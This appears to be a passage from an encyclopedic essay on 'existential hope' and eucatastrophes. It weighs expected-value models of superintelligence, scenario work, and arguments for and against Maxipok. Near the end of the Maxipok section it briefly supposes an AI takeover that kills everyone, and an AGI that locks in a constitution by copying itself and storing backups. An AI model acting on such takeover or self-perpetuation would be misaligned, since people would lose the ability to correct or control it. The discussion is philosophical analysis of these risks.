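The case for human enhancement is weaker because it would probably come gradually, through better drugs, gene editing and implants, and somebody would be likely to use the technology once it existed. Enhancement could still qualify if an unexpected advance made people much less likely to destroy themselves, or able to live much better lives than anyone can now.

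### Beneficial AI

For "friendly" AI to happen, someone has to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and it has to turn out well. These two events have different odds. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar separation when it defines a probability of human extinction *given* that transformative AI arrives. It describes transformative AI as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans.

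Suppose that a future with good superintelligence is worth 100, one with bad superintelligence 0, and one without any superintelligence 10. Suppose also that nobody expected anyone to build it, so the future's expected value starts at 10.

| Chance that it turns out well | Expected value once someone builds it | Effect of building it | Effect of its then turning out well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | multiplied by 9 | multiplied by 1.1 |
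| 50% | 50 | multiplied by 5 | multiplied by 2 |
| 10% | 10 | no change | multiplied by 10 |
| 5% | 5 | loses 50% | multiplied by 20 |

For an optimist who gives superintelligence a 90% chance of turning out well, building it is the eucatastrophe, and the good outcome is only what they expected. For someone who puts the chance at 10%, building it doesn't change the expected value, but a good outcome would increase that value tenfold. For someone who puts it at 5%, building it is an existential catastrophe by Greaves's more lenient threshold, and a good outcome would be a very unlikely recovery. Pessimists therefore have more reason than optimists to call a good outcome a eucatastrophe.

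Forethought's *Better Futures* puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophes of every kind this century above 80%, and describes that view as widely held. At 80%, getting through the century would multiply expected value by only 1.25. But the essay also puts the expected value of a future that avoids catastrophe at less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, today's expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future, and a nearly ideal future would multiply it by about 12. On these numbers, an AI that led to a nearly ideal future would be a eucatastrophe, but merely surviving AI would not.

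If people already expect superintelligence, their estimate of expected value includes its arrival, so building it no longer brings the gains or losses in the table. The only remaining candidate is superintelligence turning out well. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticizes the expectation that superintelligence will arrive and links it to a belief in exponential progress that some AI leaders treat as beyond doubt.

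An agreement between governments to delay superintelligence might qualify. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2026, recommends that the United States and China delay it from 2030 to 2040. Ten years are negligible on the scale of the long-term future, but if people used them to raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 50%, the agreement would increase the future's expected value fivefold. Reaching the good outcome would then only double it, so the agreement would have a better claim to be the eucatastrophe.

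A good outcome may also need more than an AI that leaves people alive. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, an essay from January 2026, considers a world that superintelligence controls. It separates the question of which goals the AI would need to guarantee humanity a good future from the question of what would justify people in trusting it to act on their behalf. Of the two, only the goals could make the AI's creation a eucatastrophe, and people might live well under such an AI for decades before they had good reason to trust it. The essay also warns that people might give up control gradually and voluntarily, and notice only when they could no longer take it back. It would then be hard to say when the future was decided, whether for better or worse.

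### Tool AI and d/acc

The non-profit Foresight Institute published two scenarios for a better future with AI in *AI Pathways* (2025), as part of its Existential Hope programme. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them using interviews and feedback from experts, including Owen Cotton-Barratt. Both scenarios run to 2035, and Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents them as starting points for criticism, not predictions.

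In the Tool AI scenario, developers focus on powerful systems with limited agency, which assist people instead of acting on their own. Supporters hope these tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most things a person can, without the risks of building it.

The other scenario is named after "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains that this means speeding up technology while favouring what helps people defend themselves over what helps them cause harm. In Foresight Institute's version, many separate groups advance science, governance and infrastructure, using technologies that help them coordinate.

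Both scenarios mostly describe gradual improvement. If expected value rose by 7% a year, it would nearly double in a decade, but no single year's gain would come close to qualifying as a eucatastrophe.

Tool AI contains a possible turning point, because somebody has to stop developers from building AGI. If an unexpected agreement did this, and good tools made a future without superintelligence worth 50 instead of 10, expected value would rise from 10 to 50 for someone who had expected superintelligence and gave it a 10% chance of turning out well. It would fall from 90 to 50 for someone who gave it a 90% chance. Even for the pessimist, the agreement would qualify as a eucatastrophe only if it were likely to last well beyond 2035, since otherwise it might only postpone the danger.

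The d/acc scenario has no obvious moment of this kind. It relies on many groups and inventions, so no single decision matters very much. It could improve the future as much as a treaty would without producing a eucatastrophe.

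## Whether to aim for gains as well as avoid losses

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought some people were already seeking existential eucatastrophes, as they advised. While others worked to avert specific threats, these people were trying to make the world "robustly well-prepared to face whatever obstacles come". In a January 2015 forum post, Cotton-Barratt explained that increasing existential hope means finding something that would greatly improve the future's expected value and then trying to achieve it. His examples were governments that plan for the long term and a society where it is normal to care about avoiding suffering.

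Both examples work largely by making bad outcomes less likely. Cotton-Barratt himself said that long-term governance might help by lowering existential risk, and that a change in values might help by making vast future suffering less likely. Greaves finds the link between preparation and eucatastrophe unclear. If the obstacles ahead are existential catastrophes, preparing for them is just a general way of reducing existential risk.

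The LessWrong announcement of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report shows how hard it is to separate the two aims. It gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example of reducing risk, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, despite its name, as an example of increasing hope. But it added that the Institute would also be increasing hope if it aimed to build a safe AI. One commenter saw the difference as a matter of strategy, because people who think only about risks may concentrate on tackling each one directly when it would be better to aim for "a positive intermediate state". Good government, for example, would help against threats nobody has thought of yet.

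### Trajectory changes

Cotton-Barratt compared existential hope with an idea from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis. Beckstead used "trajectory" to mean the rough course of the future, including how rich and happy people are at different times and which technologies they have. A positive trajectory change puts our descendants on a better course.

According to Cotton-Barratt, it is extremely hard to tell when a trajectory change happens, because nobody knows how the long-term future will go. Expected value is much easier to judge. Suppose a new constitution raises the chance of lasting good government from 10% to 40%. A well-informed observer could see at once that prospects had improved, but nobody would know for centuries whether the world's trajectory had changed. If the constitution later collapsed, expected value would have risen for a time without any lasting change in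 trajectory.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats humanity's trajectory as a curve showing the value at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of the whole future, and the area between an old curve and a new one is the value of the change. Reducing existential risk can therefore be compared, by the same measure, with improving humanity's values or speeding up progress.

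Faster progress is a doubtful gain. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that its value depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. If everything happens a year early, including extinction, people reach each stage sooner but don't spend any longer at the best ones. If the date of extinction stays the same, they gain a year at the end, when life may be at its best. But one extra year is far too little for a eucatastrophe if the future lasts a million years.

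### Competing for the future

One commenter on LessWrong worried that seeking eucatastrophes could be dangerous. They expected people to have the most influence over the future when someone creates advanced AI, and wanted everyone to cooperate then to avoid disaster. They feared that people would instead quarrel and "all try to create personal eucatastrophes".

Suppose two rival powers each value a future built on their own ideals at 100, one built on the other's at 20, and extinction at 0. They can share control, which each values at 55, or race for it, with a 30% chance of killing everyone. If each is equally likely to win, each would value the race at 0.7 × 60 = 42. But a power that believes it has a 75% chance of winning would value the race at 0.7 × 80 = 56, and might decide to race. Both would find it easier to agree on avoiding extinction than on whose ideals should prevail.

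William MacAskill, a philosopher who works with the research organisation Forethought, favours aiming for "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Existential risk would be very low, and people with many different moral views could flourish. Rivals might accept this more readily than each other's utopias, but they would still have to agree on how to keep the choice of future open.

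### The case against Maxipok

Since even small reductions in existential risk can have enormous expected value, Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that following this rule can lead people to miss better opportunities and even do harm.

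They compare each action with a baseline in which people waste the time or money it would have used. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Counting a catastrophe as worth nothing, the action changes expected value by

(*P*<sub>action</sub> − *P*<sub>baseline</sub>) × *K*<sub>baseline</sub> + *P*<sub>action</sub> × (*K*<sub>action</sub> − *K*<sub>baseline</sub>).

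Existential impact comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, while trajectory impact comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Suppose there are no other threats, and the future without this government is worth 100 if people survive. The government's existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so expected value falls from 99 to 95.

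Maxipok still recommends the government, because a 5% loss is much too small to be an existential catastrophe. Whether the government raises expected value depends on the size of the extinction risk. If the risk were 10%, the government would raise expected value from 90 to 95.

MacAskill and Assadi recommend delaying permanent decisions or improving them. Governments could set major treaties to expire unless renewed, and could agree to a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. People could also spread power over advanced AI so that no single country or company dominates, and debate moral questions widely before anything becomes permanent.

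Protection against disaster can also rule out future improvements. David Manheim, who works on long-term risks, discusses this tension in Foresight Institute's *Eucatastrophes & Dynamic Stability*, a podcast episode whose description warns against both existential catastrophe and "locking in the existentially wasteful status quo". Suppose civilisation is on course for a future worth 10 but has a 20% chance of reaching one worth 100. Its expected value is 28. A government that made the status quo permanent would reduce this to 10, a loss of 64%. If losing half of the expected value counts as an existential catastrophe, this would be one, even though nobody's life had become worse.

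Eucatastrophes can raise either part of MacAskill and Assadi's formula, the chance of survival or the value of surviving. A mission that deflects an asteroid against the odds raises the chance of survival. But if that chance stays at 90% while an unexpected reform raises the value of surviving from 10 to 100, expected value rises from 9 to 90 entirely through trajectory impact. The case against Maxipok therefore supports seeking gains, but doesn't show that any single huge gain is available. The "grand challenges" that MacAskill and Assadi want people to tackle only have to meet a much lower bar. They are events where people's decisions change expected value by at least 0.1%, and it would take almost 700 gains of that size to double expected value.

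The version of Maxipok that MacAskill and Assadi reject is also demanding. Under it, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action with close to the best overall impact also has close to the best existential impact. One reader objected that Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, so it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. The objection has some force, because "improve whatever becomes permanent" is harder to apply than "prevent catastrophe". MacAskill and Assadi show that Maxipok can fail, but they would need a different argument to show that people following their advice would usually do better. In their summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, they add that their argument doesn't make reducing existential risk any less valuable in absolute terms.

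### Are futures all or nothing?

Maxipok would be good advice if nearly all possible futures were either close to the best or close to worthless, and people could not bring about anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this view Dichotomy. Bostrom himself wrote that existential risk would be a less useful concept if futures varied continuously in how good they were.

He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best course over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%. They reply with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of a change of heart.

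Great wealth might make people more generous, since there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy spending on themselves. Even people with only a weak wish to do good could then devote most of their resources to it. But some selfish desires have no such limit. People might collect star systems as others collect stamps, or compete endlessly to be the richest. Generous people could also be wrong about what is good, and fill the galaxy with temples to their god.

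Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit. In one possible future, a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, with little suffering and no environmental destruction. Few would give this up for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that this future is already fairly close to the best possible one. If most surviving civilisations would do about as well, survival would be nearly all that mattered.

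This argument works only if the ceiling on goodness is low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that we aren't near it already. Badness also seems to have no such limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. There are roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, so even a tiny chance of hells filling them all could outweigh everything good. The best course might then be to promote extinction, which contradicts Maxipok.

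Alternatively, the best uses of resources might be over a thousand times better than almost anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call the best use "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. If so, a civilisation would achieve nearly all the value it could by making valorium, and almost none otherwise.

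It is unclear how extreme the best experiences can be. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of physical intensity, and pleasure may work the same way.

Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide the universe. If those who make valorium control 30% of the resources, the future achieves about 30% of its possible value, and giving them another 1% would improve the future without preventing a catastrophe. The division could last, because the distances between stars may make a star system much easier to defend than to conquer. But one reader pointed out that if the universe were divided among a vast number of groups, their differences could average out, making the total value hard to change. Surviving long enough to settle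 space would then matter most.

MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who is uncertain, giving some weight to Dichotomy and some to its rivals, should expect a spread of outcomes, including middling ones. This argument fails if the best futures are so much better under Dichotomy that they dominate the average. But letting them dominate would, by the same reasoning, favour ever more extreme theories, which they think is a reason to distrust that reasoning.

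A weaker form of Dichotomy may still hold despite these replies. The reader who defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb suggested that most lock-ins predictably leading away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value, and so are existential catastrophes. Under Maxipok, we would then already have reason to prevent them. Its critics would still be right about milder cases, such as the world government that loses 5% of the value.

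Another argument for Maxipok assumes that the effects of everything except existential catastrophe fade over time. But if even global dictatorships eventually fade, all that matters is whether civilisation survives in some form, so an AI takeover that killed everyone would not count as a disaster if the AI carried civilisation on. MacAskill and Assadi think a lasting lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. An AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself exactly, storing backups and checking that its goals had not changed. A dictator who held power for only ten years might use those years to secure another twenty, and gain such an AI in that time.

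### Surviving and flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) compares the two aims using a simple model. It multiplies Surviving, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, by Flourishing, the expected value of the future if no such catastrophe occurs, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future.

With the earlier figures of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, an extra percentage point of Surviving adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, while an extra point of Flourishing adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, or eight times as much. Forethought prefers to compare equal proportional reductions in each shortfall. Surviving falls short by 20 points and Flourishing by 90, so removing 1% of either shortfall adds 0.2 points to Surviving or 0.9 points to Flourishing. The increase in Flourishing then adds 36 times as much value.

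| Surviving | Flourishing | Advantage of Flourishing, per percentage point | Advantage of Flourishing, per 1% of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 8 times | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 19 times | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 99 times | 9,801 times |

Forethought puts the advantage of increasing Flourishing over increasing Surviving at around 100 times. This estimate depends heavily on optimism about survival and pessimism about what follows. For someone who put Surviving at 10% and Flourishing at 50%, an extra percentage point of Surviving would add five times as much value as an extra point of Flourishing.

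The risk of catastrophe and Flourishing may also be linked. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and Flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. Average Flourishing is 10%. But if people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world. Expected Flourishing is then only 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what the average suggests. Forethought acknowledges that the link could run the other way. If computers can do far more with the same resources than anyone realises, AI may be more dangerous, but a good future could also contain more value.

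The model assumes that surviving is better than not surviving. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a critic argued that future people will probably be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse, who wrote some of the series with MacAskill, replied that they had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and didn't consider them unimportant or very unlikely. If the critic is right, raising the chance of survival would add no value on average, but improving the future would still help.

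None of this shows that people can improve Flourishing. Greaves left open whether any eucatastrophes are plausible enough to pursue, how much anyone can do to make them likelier, and at what cost. Forethought says that if its argument fails, it probably fails on tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. One organisation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but settling the legal rights of AI systems or the ownership of other solar systems would probably take regulation, perhaps across many countries. Some people would oppose that regulation out of self-interest. Much of the work may also come too early to be useful, or too late to have an effect before superintelligence arrives.

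Forethought still thinks the work is probably not hopeless. Suppose each doubling of effort normally solves a tenth of a problem. Solving a tenth of a problem ten times harder would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original effort. Forethought expects few problems to be much harder than that unless they are impossible in principle or nobody has any idea where to start. Few people work on Flourishing, so the easiest opportunities may still be available. But this only makes some progress likely, and many useful reforms would fall far short of a eucatastrophe.

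### Hope as an attitude

The Foresight Institute now uses "existential hope" to mean an outlook, whereas the 2015 report used it to mean a probability. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, elteerkers and Skoglund quote a definition from the institute's website that calls existential hope "a way of looking at the future". They disclose that elteerkers runs the institute's existential hope programme and that the two are partners. The institute had already adopted the phrase by December 2018, when its *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope* (2018) appealed for donations to help people in different fields coordinate and make positive futures more likely.

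Foresight also uses "eucatastrophe" more broadly, without saying how much expected value has to rise. Its possible examples include cryopreservation and safe fusion energy. Under the 2015 definition, fusion would count only if people might well never develop it and much of the long-term future depended on it.

Foresight Institute's *2023 Existential Hope Day Report* (2023) describes a discussion in which Ord, Hanson and others stressed the importance of envisioning positive futures. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published *Foresight Institute* (2026), a notice of a recommended $485,000 grant to expand Foresight's programme. The money is meant to produce "compelling, actionable visions" that can guide technology, with more participation from around the world.

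Other writers have also moved away from probabilities. According to Cliffipedia's entry *Existential hope*, the Cambridge researcher SJ Beard published a book in 2025 arguing that humanity needs existential hope to flourish in the face of global risks. In 2019, the anthropologist Beth Singler analysed existential hope and despair as kinds of story told by people who expect technology to transform humanity or AI to end the world. When Cotton-Barratt introduced the term, a commenter had feared that people would pair hope with despair in this way. The journalist Richard Fisher stays closer to the original idea, describing existential hope as preparing for opportunities to improve the world.

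elteerkers and Skoglund give several arguments for talking more about very good futures. People may care more about preventing disasters if they can imagine what would be lost. Hopeful language could reach technologists who dislike constant talk of danger, including those whose work could do both good and harm. A clearer idea of what to aim for might also help humanity avoid permanent dystopias. And thinking about benefits could change priorities. They suggest that making AI safe may deserve more effort than nuclear security, because safe AI could do more good than nuclear technology.

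They also warn that excitement about the future could encourage people to develop technology without enough caution, and that utopian movements have often crushed opponents in the belief that paradise was close. Resources might also do more good if spent on reducing existential risk. Skoglund thinks most people working on the long-term future should focus on this, though he is unsure where extra resources should go.

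Their evidence that hopeful visions change what people do is anecdotal. They point out that many early thinkers about existential risk, including Bostrom and Sandberg, were transhumanists, who want to use technology to take people beyond their present limits. They also quote Sandberg's remark that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it". But people who already cared about the distant future may have been more likely both to imagine it going well and to notice what could ruin it. A better test would give similar groups of people hopeful, frightening or neutral accounts of the future and compare what they later worked on or gave money to. It would also have to count anyone who built dangerous technology faster because they had become hopeful.
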